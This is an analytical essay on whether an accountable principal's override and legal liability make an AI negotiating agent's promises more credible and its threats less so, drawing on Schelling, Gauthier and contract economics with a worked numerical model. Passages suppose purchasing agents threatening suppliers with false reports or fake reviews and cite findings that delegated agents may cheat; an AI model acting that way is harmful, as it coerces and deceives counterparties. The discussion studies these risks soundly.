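# Why accountable principals can strengthen AI promises while weakening AI threats

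## Promises, threats and who stands behind an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person or firm, called its principal, without step-by-step instruction. Some of those tasks now involve bargaining with another party, called the counterparty. Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy machine parts. The agent writes to a supplier, "We will pay in 30 days." Later in the negotiation it writes, "Lower your price or we will damage your business," and makes clear that it means spreading false reports about the supplier's parts. The supplier has to decide which of these messages to believe.

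The message about payment is a promise, a commitment to do something the counterparty wants if the counterparty does its part, even though doing it leaves the speaker worse off. The message about damage is a threat, a commitment to harm the counterparty if it does not do as told, even though this also leaves the speaker worse off. The supplier knows that the manufacturer can override its agent, meaning it can stop, reverse or replace the agent's action before that action takes effect. The supplier also knows that the manufacturer bears liability, a legal duty to pay for breaking a promise or causing harm. There is a good case, though it has gaps, that override and liability together make the promise more believable and the threat less so.

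### Agents that already buy and bargain

Suppliers of large firms face a version of this problem today. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), a trade-press article from PYMNTS, reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate binding terms with suppliers, at a volume no human team could handle. It also describes a competition in which researchers from MIT Sloan and Johns Hopkins ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm agents did better than cold ones, and opposing agents routinely walked away from one instructed that only winning mattered. This result is more about how an agent's manner affects negotiations than about whether other agents believe it, since the opposing agents may have disbelieved the ruthless agent or believed it and left anyway.

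Consumers also have agents, such as OpenAI's Dots, which are assistants inside ChatGPT that browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that OpenAI opened Dots in December 2026 to subscribers paying $20 a month, in competition with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, Dots will soon have their own email addresses. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes the example of catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. A Dot doing this could easily go on to tell the internet company that the customer will leave unless the price comes down. That would also be a threat, but a lawful one, because the customer has the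 right to leave.

For now, users have the final say over an agent's spending. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that hides card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with something like a face or fingerprint scan. Before that approval, the agent can give a shop only a statement of intent, which the user can still drop. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so shops may not always be able to rely on a human having approved each order.

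### Why words about later action are doubtful

Credibility is the probability that the counterparty should assign to a promise or threat being carried out. The agent sends its message before the manufacturer has to act on it, and the manufacturer's incentives change in between. Once the parts have arrived, the manufacturer would be better off keeping the money. Once the supplier has refused to cut its price, spreading false reports would take effort, invite a lawsuit and not make the parts any cheaper. Each message was useful when the agent sent it, but acting on it later would leave the manufacturer worse off. If nothing besides the message commits the manufacturer to follow through, the message is cheap talk, meaning that there is no penalty for sending it or for failing to honor it. A supplier whose interests conflict with the manufacturer's should give it little weight.

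Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, treats promises and threats together because carrying out either one leaves its maker worse off, so the maker may have no incentive to follow through. With a promise, this problem arises when the promise succeeds, because the counterparty has done its part and payment is due, whereas with a threat it arises when the threat fails, because the counterparty has refused and the harm is still to be done.

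In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) had drawn the same contrast and applied it to the size of promises and threats. Someone who promises more than necessary has to deliver the excess, whereas a larger threat than necessary usually requires nothing extra if it works. An agent that aims only at low prices therefore has a reason to be careful with promises and free with threats. Schelling added that the risk of failure gives a threatener some reason for moderation, since a failed threat leaves him with a painful act to perform. An override removes much of that reason, because the price falls if the supplier gives in, and a manager can call the agent off if it refuses. The supplier can follow this reasoning as well as the manufacturer can, and should expect many empty threats.

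### The right to be sued, and the way out of a threat

Much of the game theory of the 1950s assumed away the problem of commitment. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) traces how Schelling's book changed this. It quotes the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who credit Schelling with first showing how much depends on whether people can make firm commitments.

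Schelling's account of promises starts with the legal privileges of a corporation, which textbooks say include the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. Being open to lawsuits is a privilege, he argues, because it gives the corporation the power to make a promise. A lender hands over money today because a court can make the borrower repay it. In a dispute, the borrower will wish it were out of the court's reach, but if it had been, it might not have gotten the loan. Similarly, a supplier can ship parts on 30 days' credit to a manufacturer it has never met because it can sue for the price.

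A promise loses its credibility when the person making it has nothing to lose by breaking it. One of Schelling's examples is a contractor who has no assets to pay damages, in a place where the law does not imprison debtors. Such a contractor is judgment-proof, meaning he has too few assets, or too much legal protection, for liability to matter. He may lose the job even if he is sincere. A purchasing agent considered apart from its principal is in much the same position. It has no assets of its own for a court to reach, so the supplier has to rely on someone behind it.

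A court also needs a way to check whether a promise was kept. Schelling pointed out that nobody can reliably check a government's agreement to stimulate exports "as much as possible". Payment within 30 days is easy to verify, but the manufacturer's liability adds very little credibility to an agent's assurance that the supplier will get "serious consideration" for next year's contract, because that is hard to verify.

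Schelling next considers to whom the speaker is bound. The manufacturer owes its promise to the supplier, who can enforce it or release the manufacturer from it. Later in the book, Schelling suggests defining a promise as a commitment that the second party controls. If the supplier controlled a threat, it would release the manufacturer at once, so the threatener has to bind himself to a third party, real or fictitious. It is hard to see who that third party would be for the false reports, since no court will order the manufacturer to spread them.

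The aftermath of a failed threat matters even more. Once the supplier has refused, the threat can no longer change the supplier's mind, and the earlier commitment is the only remaining reason to carry it out. Schelling observed that both sides then have an interest in undoing that commitment. An unpaid invoice is different because the supplier still wants the money, even if the manufacturer might like to forget the debt. The threatened party can foresee this shared interest in backing out of a threat, so any loophole it can see weakens the threat, and Schelling advised leaving as little room for discretion as possible. In a later chapter he made a similar point about wording. A threatener who says he *may* act admits that he may not, and so reveals that he has kept the power to decide.

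A manager's power to override the agent is a loophole of this kind. The manager can use it until the harm is done, and the supplier has good reason to suspect that it exists, since firms tend to supervise software that spends their money. The threat is then only that the agent will damage the supplier's business unless a manager stops it, and once the supplier has refused the demand, the manager has every reason to stop it.

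This does not eliminate the threat's credibility. Schelling distinguished undoing a commitment from ignoring it. A threatener who has staked his reputation must first disconnect the threat from that reputation, and the two sides may fail to do this even though both want to. A manufacturer with two hundred suppliers might carry out one ugly threat as a lesson to the rest. Doing so publicly would harm the manufacturer if the threatened act is unlawful, but may well be worthwhile if the act is lawful, such as taking its business elsewhere.

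Human negotiators have often used agents to get the opposite effect. In one of Schelling's examples, a principal gives its bargaining agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and lets the other side see this. In another, the principal hands the matter to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who will never have to answer for the further costs. Combining the two examples would mean using an agent that nobody can override or hold liable. Slantchev describes the extreme version, a machine that retaliates automatically and that no one can stop. The commitment is perfectly credible but very dangerous, because a false alarm would set the machine off. Guarding against false alarms generally takes human judgment, so the response would no longer be fully automatic.

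### Developer, deployer and user

"The firm behind the agent" can refer to up to three parties. The developer builds the AI system, the deployer is the business that uses the agent, and the user gives it tasks. Any of them may be the principal. When Walmart uses an AI negotiator with its suppliers, Walmart is the deployer and the obvious party for a supplier to look to, regardless of who built the model. With a dot, OpenAI is both developer and deployer, and the user is the person whose card pays for the goods.

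The distinction matters because one party may be able to stop an agent before it acts (override) while another has to pay afterwards (liability). The user of a dot can refuse a purchase by withholding a fingerprint, and OpenAI, which runs the service, can presumably change or withdraw the agent altogether. But OpenAI's technical power to stop an agent does not settle whether a shop could recover anything from the company if such a change broke a user's promise. If one party can cancel a promise and another has to pay for the cancellation, the first has little reason to hold back.

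The argument therefore needs an accountable principal, meaning one that the counterparty can identify, that a court can make pay for what the agent does, and that has a reputation to lose. If the manufacturer meets these conditions, its power to override the agent would by itself weaken both the promise and the threat, since a manager can cancel a payment as easily as an attack. But liability gives the manufacturer a reason to let the payment through and to cancel the attack. If it cancels the payment, it still owes the money and may have to defend itself in court. It may also have to pay for the damage if it lets the attack go ahead, but it owes nothing if it cancels the attack, because the supplier has no claim over a harm that never happened.

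### Why commitment power is dual-use

Research on cooperation among AI systems suggests caution about building agents that cannot go back on their word, because the ability to commit can serve harmful ends as well as helpful ones. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, writes that credible commitments can stabilise agreements that leave both sides better off, but can also make threats more effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has a section on "Commitment and Trust" that covers both threats and extortion and the mutual gains that can be lost when agents have difficulty committing. The research directions it lists include keeping humans in the loop and limiting commitment power.

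A general limit on commitment would weaken both the manufacturer's promise to pay and its threat. An accountable principal might weaken the threat without weakening the promise, and might even strengthen the promise.

### The thesis and how to test it

The thesis is that when an accountable principal can override an AI agent and is liable for what it does, the agent's promises can become more credible and its threats less credible than if nobody could stop the agent or sue over its conduct. The override also lets the principal stop the agent from keeping a promise, so an unstoppable agent that reliably paid its debts might be more trustworthy than many firms. Promises become more credible only if liability adds more credibility than the override removes, which depends on how likely a lawsuit is and how much losing one would cost the principal.

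Every threat also contains a promise, the no-harm assurance, that a counterparty who complies will not be harmed anyway. Schelling noted that in nuclear deterrence, the prospect of destruction may hold an enemy back only if the enemy also believes it will be spared if it complies. If accountability makes promises in general more believable, it may make this one more believable too, which would strengthen the threat.

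Testing the thesis first requires distinguishing promises from threats. The philosopher David Gauthier's argument that a rational agent can have reason to honour an assurance but not to carry out a failed threat is a useful guide. A numerical model can then separate the effect of override from that of liability. Next, the counterparty has to find out who must answer for the agent's promise, test whether the agent itself keeps its word, and judge whether a threat would survive human control. The test must also cover cases where the asymmetry fails or reverses. Schelling, for example, remarked that a person who cannot make an enforceable promise may be safer from extortion. The last step is to choose a design that makes an agent's promises binding but not its threats.

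## Telling a promise from a threat

A supplier can sort an agent's messages by looking ahead to the moment when the manufacturer would have to act on them. Under the test in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), a rational speaker has reason to keep its word if doing so at that moment would leave it better off than if it had never spoken, even if breaking its word would be better still. If keeping its word would not leave it better off than never having spoken, it has no such reason.

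Suppose the parts are worth $10,000 to the manufacturer, the price is $8,000, and the supplier will ship only if the agent promises payment in 30 days. Once the parts have arrived, paying leaves the manufacturer $2,000 better off than if the agent had promised nothing and no parts had come. The promise therefore passes the test, even though keeping the money would leave the manufacturer $10,000 better off. Now suppose the agent threatens to spread false reports unless the price falls, and the supplier refuses. Spreading the reports would take $500 worth of effort. Without the threat, the manufacturer would have bought the parts at the old price and kept the $500, so the threat fails the test, even if nobody could sue over it.

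### The harvest and the lane

Gauthier defends the test with two stories about farmers. In the first, adapted from Hume, two neighbors' crops ripen a week apart, and each farmer does better if they harvest together than alone. The farmer whose crops ripen first wants help now and can offer help later. To remove the usual reasons for returning a favor, Gauthier supposes that this farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, will never meet the neighbors again, and doesn't care what happens to them. Once his own crops are in, helping would take work and gain him nothing. His neighbor expects this and doesn't help him, so both harvest alone.

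The first farmer cannot get the deal by lying, because Gauthier assumes that he is a poor deceiver and that his neighbor is a good judge of sincerity. He must give a sincere assurance, but nobody can sincerely assure someone that he will do something he believes he will have sufficient reason not to do. A farmer who always chooses whatever is best from that moment on therefore cannot get a deal he wants.

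Gauthier's solution is for the farmer to choose between whole courses of action. The farmer can't choose to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because anyone with that plan isn't sincere. He can give the assurance and then help, or say nothing and harvest alone. The first course is better, and Gauthier argues that this gives the farmer a reason to help when the time comes.

Gauthier rejects the natural reply that the farmer should reconsider once his crops are in. The farmer would gladly have paid a small sum beforehand to someone who would force him to help, since that would have secured the neighbor's labor. Gauthier reasons that it makes even more sense for the farmer to resolve to help and save the money. He applies the same reasoning to Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which a rich scholar will pay you a million dollars tonight if you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that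 will make you ill for a day. You get the money before you drink and keep it even if you don't. Gauthier thinks a rational person drinks. Many philosophers find this absurd, and anyone who does should be equally doubtful of his conclusion about the farmer.

The test allows people to break some promises. Someone who promises to attend a trivial meeting, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, would have done better to promise nothing and may rationally stay away. But a buyer who offers $100 for something he could have had for $50 should still pay, provided it is worth $100 to him. The same applies to a manufacturer that finds it has agreed to pay too much for parts. If it paid only when it still liked the price, no supplier could safely give it credit.

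In the second story, a lane connects two farms to the public road. The farmers have maintained the shared stretch together, until the one at the far end announces that he will stop, expecting the nearer farmer to do all the work. The nearer farmer threatens to let the lane fall apart. If the threat works, they share the maintenance again, which is his best outcome. If it fails, he can maintain the lane alone, which is his second best, or carry out the threat and leave both of them with a ruined lane. Carrying it out would leave him worse off than if he had said nothing and maintained the lane alone. He can see this in advance, so he can't sincerely intend to do it, and a neighbor who judges sincerity well will not believe him.

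Gauthier concludes that a rational agent can sincerely give assurances but can't normally make sincere threats. Neither story involves a court, a contract or a manager with an override, so the asymmetry doesn't depend on the law. The law adds some protection where Gauthier's assumptions don't hold. For example, a supplier reading an AI agent's email can't judge the agent's sincerity the way one farmer can judge another's, and a manager can override the agent even if it sincerely intends to pay.

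### When keeping a promise turns out badly

Gauthier found a difficulty in his own account. In a variant of the harvest story, he scores how well each farmer's life goes. If the neighbor doesn't help, the neighbor scores 9 and the first farmer scores 5. If they help each other, the neighbor scores 10, and the first farmer scores 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Mutual help is worth (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 0) = 6.4 to the first farmer on average, which is more than 5, so the assurance looks worth giving. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word leaves him with 0, when he would have had 5 if he had never given it. He should then break it, by Gauthier's test.

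The first farmer could promise to help only if his luck is good. The neighbor would then expect (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8, which is less than the 9 from staying at home. Only an unconditional assurance would win the neighbor's help, and the first farmer can't sincerely give one. A long-term purchase order raises the same problem, since a manufacturer that agrees in January to buy parts in June may no longer need them by then.

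A court can make this deal work when reasoning alone can't. A first farmer who takes the help and gives none back scores 10 whatever his luck, so a penalty of more than 10 would make him keep his word even in the bad case. He would have reason to agree to the penalty beforehand, because 6.4 is more than 5. Liability therefore matters most for promises that may turn out badly for whoever keeps them.

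Gauthier once avoided the difficulty by holding that if it was rational to make a commitment, it is rational to carry it out in any situation the speaker foresaw. On this view it is rational to keep a risky promise, but also to carry out threats, including threats of nuclear retaliation, which can be worth making given the odds. He gave up this view because someone whose threat has failed now knows that threatening was not the best course, whereas a farmer whose neighbor has just helped him learns no such thing about his promise.

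### A standing policy of threats

Gauthier's account still allows threats that are part of a general policy. A firm may adopt a policy of retaliating against any competitor that cuts prices. If one act of retaliation loses money, the firm should compare its position with where it would be without the policy. If a manufacturer's threats have already won it $20,000 in price cuts, spending $500 to carry out one that failed still leaves it ahead. The policy can't include what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, because carrying them out would lose the firm more than the whole policy could gain. He also suspected that such policies benefit the threatener only against people who are less than fully rational, because the rational response to a habitual threatener may be a policy of resistance.

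Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, reports that Gauthier later accepted an objection to this, which she credits to Joe Mintoff. The first threat under the policy might fail, and nothing guarantees that later threats will make up the loss, so a rational agent could never make the first one. The objection is weaker against an agent that negotiates with two hundred suppliers at once, if a fair number of them usually give in. A supplier therefore needs to know whether a threat is a one-off or part of a practice that has worked on others.

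Finkelstein herself thinks the real divide is between sure commitments and risky ones. In her example, Abigail wants a job and threatens to tell Burt's wife about his affair if he applies for it too. Stopping him is worth $1,000 to Abigail, and the threat cuts the chance that he applies from 0.8 to 0.6, so it is worth $200 to her. Telling his wife would cost Abigail $300, because she is the other party to the affair. Before Burt decides, her expected cost is only 0.6 × $300 = $180, since he might not apply, and the threat looks worthwhile. Once he has applied, she faces the full $300, which is more than the threat was worth. Finkelstein concludes that making this threat would be irrational, but that a similar one would be rational if it cost less than $200 to carry out.

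Her argument depends on counting a better chance of success as a benefit to Abigail, even though Burt applied anyway. Someone who thinks a losing lottery ticket was worth nothing will side with Gauthier. But if Finkelstein is right, threats that cost little to carry out can be credible, and software can make that cost very low for some threats. An agent could post a hundred false reviews of a supplier for almost nothing. Liability would then have to make the threat expensive to carry out again.

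### If Gauthier is wrong

On the orthodox view of rationality, an action is rational only if it is the best one available when the agent acts. *Credible Threats* (2025) describes the usual test in game theory, under which a threat is not credible if carrying it out would not be in the player's interest. The same reasoning applies to promises, so the retiring farmer's assurance is worthless. Credibility has to come from something outside the threat or promise itself. *Credible Commitments* (Slantchev, 2014) lists ways to make either one credible, which are reducing one's own freedom of action, changing the later payoffs, and manipulating risk.

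If the orthodox view is right, promises are more believable than threats only where something external supports the promises and not the threats. Contract law does this for the manufacturer, so the case for accountable principals still holds, but it rests entirely on liability and reputation. Gauthier could allow that a promise from a principal with no assets and no reputation might still be worth something, whereas an orthodox theorist would give it no weight.

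MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that Gauthier's theory collapses into the orthodox one. Once the neighbor has helped, the first farmer would do better to form a new intention not to return the favor. The aim that led him to form the first intention now gives him reason to replace it, and the neighbor can foresee this. According to MacIntosh, Gauthier replied in correspondence that a farmer whose commitments lapse in this way does not have the most advantageous way of reasoning. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how a farmer who still wants the same things could avoid the lapse.

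MacIntosh also doubts that promises and threats differ in kind. Keeping a promise and carrying out a threat both mean giving up an advantage at the time of acting, although the promiser is still better off than with no deal. Someone who refuses to threaten also gives up something, a good chance at the best outcome. MacIntosh also argues that Gauthier's position is incoherent. An agent might benefit from having itself brainwashed into wanting revenge, so that its threats would deter. On Gauthier's theory, the agent should arrange this because it would benefit, but should not arrange it because it would end up with an intention that the theory rules out.

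His own remedy is for the agent to change what it wants. If the farmer comes to care more about keeping his word than about saving himself a week's work, he will help without being tempted not to. But the same remedy makes threats rational too, so it doesn't create an asymmetry between promises and threats. People can't easily revise their desires, but a developer can try to train an AI agent to value keeping its word. Unless the training separates promises from threats, the agent may carry out both.

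### Six messages from the same agent

The table applies Gauthier's test to six things the manufacturer's agent might write, leaving lawsuits against the manufacturer aside.

| What the agent writes | The manufacturer's position if it acts, compared with silence | Kind of message |
|---|---|---|
| "We will pay in 30 days." | Better, because it has the parts | Promise |
| "Lower your price or we will damage your business." | Worse, by the cost of the attack | Threat |
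| "New safety rules will bar your current parts from March." | Nothing to act on | Warning |
| "At that price we will buy from your competitor." | No worse, if the competitor is cheaper | Refusal to deal |
| "Refund the faulty batch or we will sue." | Worse, if suing costs more than it recovers | Lawful threat |
| "Cut your price by 5% and we will double our next order. Refuse and we will cancel the order you have." | Better if it doubles the order, worse if it cancels | Mixed offer |

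Wording sometimes helps distinguish a promise from a threat. In *Promises and Threats with Conditionals and Disjunctions*, van Rooij and Franke (2010) observe that "if you do this, I'll do that" can express either, whereas "do this, or I'll do that" can express only a threat. But an agent can easily make a threat without using the word "or", so its absence is weak evidence of a promise.

Anderson's *On the Immorality of Threatening* distinguishes a warning, which reports a situation that exists anyway, from a threat, which creates one. By this distinction, the message about safety rules is a warning. The supplier should check whether the rules are real, since a false warning is a deception, but it need not ask whether the manufacturer would follow through. An agent can make a threat look like a warning by presenting its principal's plans as news. If the agent says, "I should let you know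 that head office blacklists suppliers who refuse," the supplier should treat this as a threat, because head office is making the demand and can drop the blacklist whenever it likes.

A manufacturer that tells its supplier it will switch to a cheaper competitor needs no special commitment to follow through, because it loses nothing by switching. Gauthier makes the same point about the harvest, where telling someone you won't help them if they don't help you is not a threat. If the competitor is actually more expensive, switching would hurt both the manufacturer and the supplier, so the same statement is a threat like the one about the lane, though a lawful one. The supplier can't tell the difference from the statement alone and has to find out what its competitors charge.

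Similarly, the supplier should believe the threat to sue if the manufacturer would recover more than it spends, because the manufacturer would then have reason to sue whatever it said earlier. The supplier has more reason to doubt the threat if the suit would lose money. Threatening a lawful act can still be illegitimate. Kiener's *Coercion* describes theorists who count a proposal as illegitimate when it ties a legitimate act to an unrelated demand, such as threatening to report someone's crimes unless they enroll in a clinical trial. An agent does much the same when it offers to overlook a supplier's safety violations in return for a discount.

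The mixed offer, which philosophers sometimes call a "throffer", contains a promise and a threat that need to be judged separately. Doubling the order at a lower price would leave the manufacturer better off than if it had made no offer, assuming it can use the parts, while canceling an order it needs would leave it worse off. The supplier therefore has more reason to believe the promised reward than the threatened punishment, even though both came in one message.

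### What the supplier was entitled to expect

Whether something counts as a harm depends on the baseline it is compared with. A buyer that stops ordering leaves its supplier worse off than last year, but that alone hardly makes the decision a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout, gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's version of this point, that a merchant who raises his prices is making his customers a worse offer, not threatening them.

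The best-known example, from Robert Nozick, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion. A slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should be beating the slave at all. When these two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer instead asks whether the speaker proposes to leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often depends on whether the speaker would violate the recipient's rights.

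Wertheimer's test suits commerce better, because a contract usually records what each side is owed. Suppose the manufacturer has placed an order every spring for ten years, though no contract requires it, and its agent says there will be no order this spring unless the price falls. The supplier expected the order but had no right to it, so the agent is making a tougher offer. Now suppose the manufacturer habitually pays 60 days late, and its agent writes, "Cut next year's price and we will pay this invoice on time." Payment on time would be better than the supplier's usual treatment, but the supplier is already entitled to it, so the agent is threatening to withhold money that the manufacturer owes.

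The supplier should take this threat seriously. Withholding the money costs the manufacturer nothing if nobody can make it pay, so Gauthier's reason for doubting threats does not apply. The supplier has to rely on liability, which can make late payment more expensive than paying on time. It should also reconsider the agent's other promises because, as Anderson points out, someone who threatens to break a promise has apparently shown that she doesn't regard herself as bound by it.

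## Calculating what override and liability each do to credibility

A supplier deciding whether to spend money based on a manufacturer's promise needs to know how likely the manufacturer is to keep it. A small model can calculate that probability and show how much of it comes from the override and how much from liability. The model is only an illustration, and its amounts, in thousands of dollars, are made up.

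Suppose the manufacturer's agent promises to buy next year's parts from the supplier if the supplier installs new tooling. The tooling costs 50 and is useless for anything else. The order would bring the supplier 80. Keeping the promise would cost the manufacturer 40, because by next year a competitor will be cheaper. The agent also threatens to spread false reports unless the supplier cuts its prices by 50 in total. The reports would cost the supplier 200 in lost business.

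### The model

Let *o* be the probability that a manager at the manufacturer reviews the matter in time and makes the final decision. Otherwise the agent acts alone and does what it said with probability *a* = 0.6. It may fail for many reasons. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies one of them, that agents promise things they lack the means to do. Since *a* is the same for promises and threats, any difference in their credibility has to come from the manufacturer or the law.

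A manager who decides will keep the promise if breaking it would cost more than keeping it:

*c* < *qD* + *R*

Here *c* is the cost of keeping the promise (40), *q* is the chance that a court enforces the supplier's claim (0.8), *D* is the damages it would award (60), and *R* is the value of the reputation the manufacturer would lose (20). Breaking the promise has an expected cost of 0.8 × 60 + 20 = 68, which is more than 40, so the manager keeps it. Without liability, breaking it would cost only the 20 in reputation, so the manager would break it.

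The manager will carry out the threat only if looking tough is worth more than the attack costs:

*T* > *k* + *qL*

*T* is the gain in reputation for toughness (5), *k* is the cost of the attack itself (10), and *L* is the damages for the harm (100). The attack costs 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 90 with liability and 10 without it. Both costs exceed the gain of 5, so the manager calls off the attack in both cases.

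The credibility of the promise is then *o* + (1 − *o*)*a* if a manager would keep it, and (1 − *o*)*a* if a manager would break it. The same formulas give the credibility of the threat. When the manufacturer is liable, any damages go to the supplier, so a broken promise still brings the supplier 48 on average, and an attack costs it 200 − 80 = 120 instead of 200. The supplier accepts the promise if the promise is worth more than the 50 the supplier has to stake, and gives in to the threat if defying it would cost more than 50 on average.

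| | Chance the promise is good | Worth of the promise | Chance of the attack | Expected cost of defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override, no liability | 0.60 | 48 (refuses) | 0.60 | 120 (yields) |
| Liability only | 0.60 | 67.2 (accepts) | 0.60 | 72 (yields) |
| Override only | 0.06 | 4.8 (refuses) | 0.06 | 12 (resists) |
| Override and liability | 0.96 | 78.72 (accepts) | 0.06 | 7.2 (resists) |

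The rows with an override set *o* at 0.9, and the others set it at 0.

### Four kinds of principal

With neither override nor liability, credibility depends only on how likely the agent is to do what it said. The promise is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48, slightly less than the cost of tooling, and the threat has an expected cost of 0.6 × 200 = 120. The supplier turns down the order and gives in to the threat. A more reliable agent would strengthen both messages. If it always did what it said, the promise would be worth the full 80 and the threat would cost the full 200.

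*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on people and AI, reports that delegating to autonomous agents seems to work as a commitment, because participants can't change course during a game. It adds that delegation may also lead to more selfish behavior and even cheating. Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments are credible only to the extent that a human can't intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate them. In the first row of the table, that is a good reason to delegate threats but not quite a good enough reason to delegate promises.

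Liability alone changes what the supplier gets afterwards but not what the agent does, since the agent in the model pays no damages and ignores them. The promise is now worth 48 + 0.4 × 48 = 67.2, so the supplier installs the tooling. Defying the threat costs 0.6 × 120 = 72, so the supplier still gives in. Even if courts always enforced the supplier's claim, defiance would cost 60.

Adding an override without liability cuts the credibility of both the threat and the promise to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The manager cancels the attack, which is good for the supplier, but also cancels the order.

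With both override and liability, a manager who steps in makes sure the manufacturer places the order, so the promise fails only when no manager steps in and the agent fails too. The promise's credibility is 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.96, and its expected value is 0.96 × 80 + 0.04 × 48 = 78.72. The threat's credibility stays at 0.06, so defying it costs the supplier an expected 0.06 × 120 = 7.2. This is the only row in which the supplier believes the promise and ignores the threat.

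### Why liability separates them

In the model, liability pushes the manager's two decisions in opposite directions, while the override only gives those decisions to someone who will do whatever is in their interest at the time.

The table understates how much liability weakens threats, because a manager with so little to gain from looking tough would call off the attack anyway. Suppose instead that many suppliers are watching the manufacturer and a reputation for toughness is worth 30. With an override but no liability, the manager now carries out the threat, since the attack costs only 10. The threat's credibility rises to 0.96 and defying it costs 192, while the promise is still worth only 4.8. The override therefore produces a firm that breaks its promises and carries out its threats. Making the firm liable reverses both decisions, because the attack would then cost 90 and gain only 30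 in reputation. Liability is not enough to prevent the attack when toughness is worth more than 90, or when the threatened act is lawful and *L* is zero.

Reputation can partly substitute for liability. A manufacturer that would lose more than 40 in future business by dropping the order will keep its promise even if nobody can sue. But the supplier has to be confident that the manufacturer will still care about future business when it decides whether to drop the order.

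### Override as a way of breaking promises

The English Crown under the Stuart kings had something close to an override without liability. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) describes a one-year loan of about £100,000 that the Crown raised in London in 1617 at 10%. At the end of the year the Crown paid the interest, refused to repay the principal and demanded a renewal. It then paid no interest for several years, lowered the rate to 8% on its own authority, and repaid the lenders only in 1628. Going to court gave lenders little help, because the Crown dismissed judges who ruled against it, and the Star Chamber, a royal court, could reverse some judgments against the Crown.

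After the Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14% on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s and between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade. Because lenders supplied so much money at falling rates, even though a war with France had increased the government's need for it, North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to trust the government's promises.

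Historians still argue about how sudden the change was. Some of the reforms came before 1688, and the Crown had already been able to borrow more than a million pounds before it suspended payments on that debt in 1672. The settlement also restricted the override and strengthened the courts at the same time, so we can't use it to determine how much each contributed. The forced loans are clearer evidence because they show how a principal treated its promises when it could override them freely and had no court to fear.

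The Crown had good reason to protect its reputation because it kept needing new loans, but North and Weingast explain why this wasn't enough. A ruler fighting a war for survival cares much less about being able to borrow in ten years, and war is also when money is shortest. In the model, *R* shrinks just as *c* grows. A manufacturer close to bankruptcy is in a similar position. Even if it places no value on its reputation, expected damages of 48 exceed the 40 it would save by dropping the order, but only if it has the assets to pay them.

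If the manufacturer announces that its agent has full authority and that managers won't interfere, the supplier still shouldn't set *o* at zero, because the announcement is itself another promise. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) assert in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. A boss can delegate informally, through an understanding that both sides have reason to honor.

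Someone other than the boss may be able to override the agent's promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested AI agents in simulated workplace chats and found that larger models and models set to reason before answering drop a promise when anyone directly tells them to. The paper argues that standing, not rank, should decide who can release an agent. An employee who tells the purchasing agent to forget about the order may have no standing to release it and no damages to pay. As far as the agent's behavior is concerned, this is an override without liability, even if the manufacturer later has to compensate the supplier.

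### Damages as insurance

In the model, damages deter the manager from breaking the promise and compensate the supplier if the promise fails anyway. When the agent acts alone, only compensation matters, and it accounts for the entire increase in the promise's value from 48 to 67.2. Deterrence matters far more when a manager usually decides. With both override and liability, the promise is worth 78.72, of which only 1.92 comes from compensation.

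The economics of contract law treats override and liability together. In *On the Design of Contracts and Remedies for Breach* (Shavell, 1981), a seller who must pay damages breaks a contract only if doing so is still worthwhile after paying them, perhaps because production has become unexpectedly expensive or someone else has offered more. The buyer and seller would often have agreed to excuse the seller in those cases if they had taken the trouble to write them into the contract. With full information and no negotiating costs, they would want performance whenever it costs the seller less than it is worth to the buyer.

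By that standard, the manufacturer should place the order if doing so costs it less than 80. In the model it does so only up to a cost of 68, so it will break some promises worth keeping. This limit depends on how the court measures damages. If the court only returned the 50 the supplier spent on tooling, which Shavell calls the reliance measure, the manager would keep the promise up to a cost of 60. If the court awarded the full 80 the supplier expected, the limit would be 84, which is slightly too high because the manufacturer also wants to protect its reputation.

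If a court were certain to award full damages, the supplier would also be indifferent between getting the order and getting the money. Polinsky (1981), in *Risk Sharing Through Breach of Contract Remedies*, analyzes such damages as insurance. In one example, a buyer expects to gain $1,000 from some goods, and there is a 5% chance that an outsider will offer the seller $10,000 for them. With full damages, the buyer gets $1,000 of value whether or not the seller breaks the contract, and the seller keeps the rest of the windfall. This is the best way to share the risk if the buyer dislikes risk and the seller doesn't mind it. A small supplier facing a large manufacturer is probably in a similar position to that buyer.

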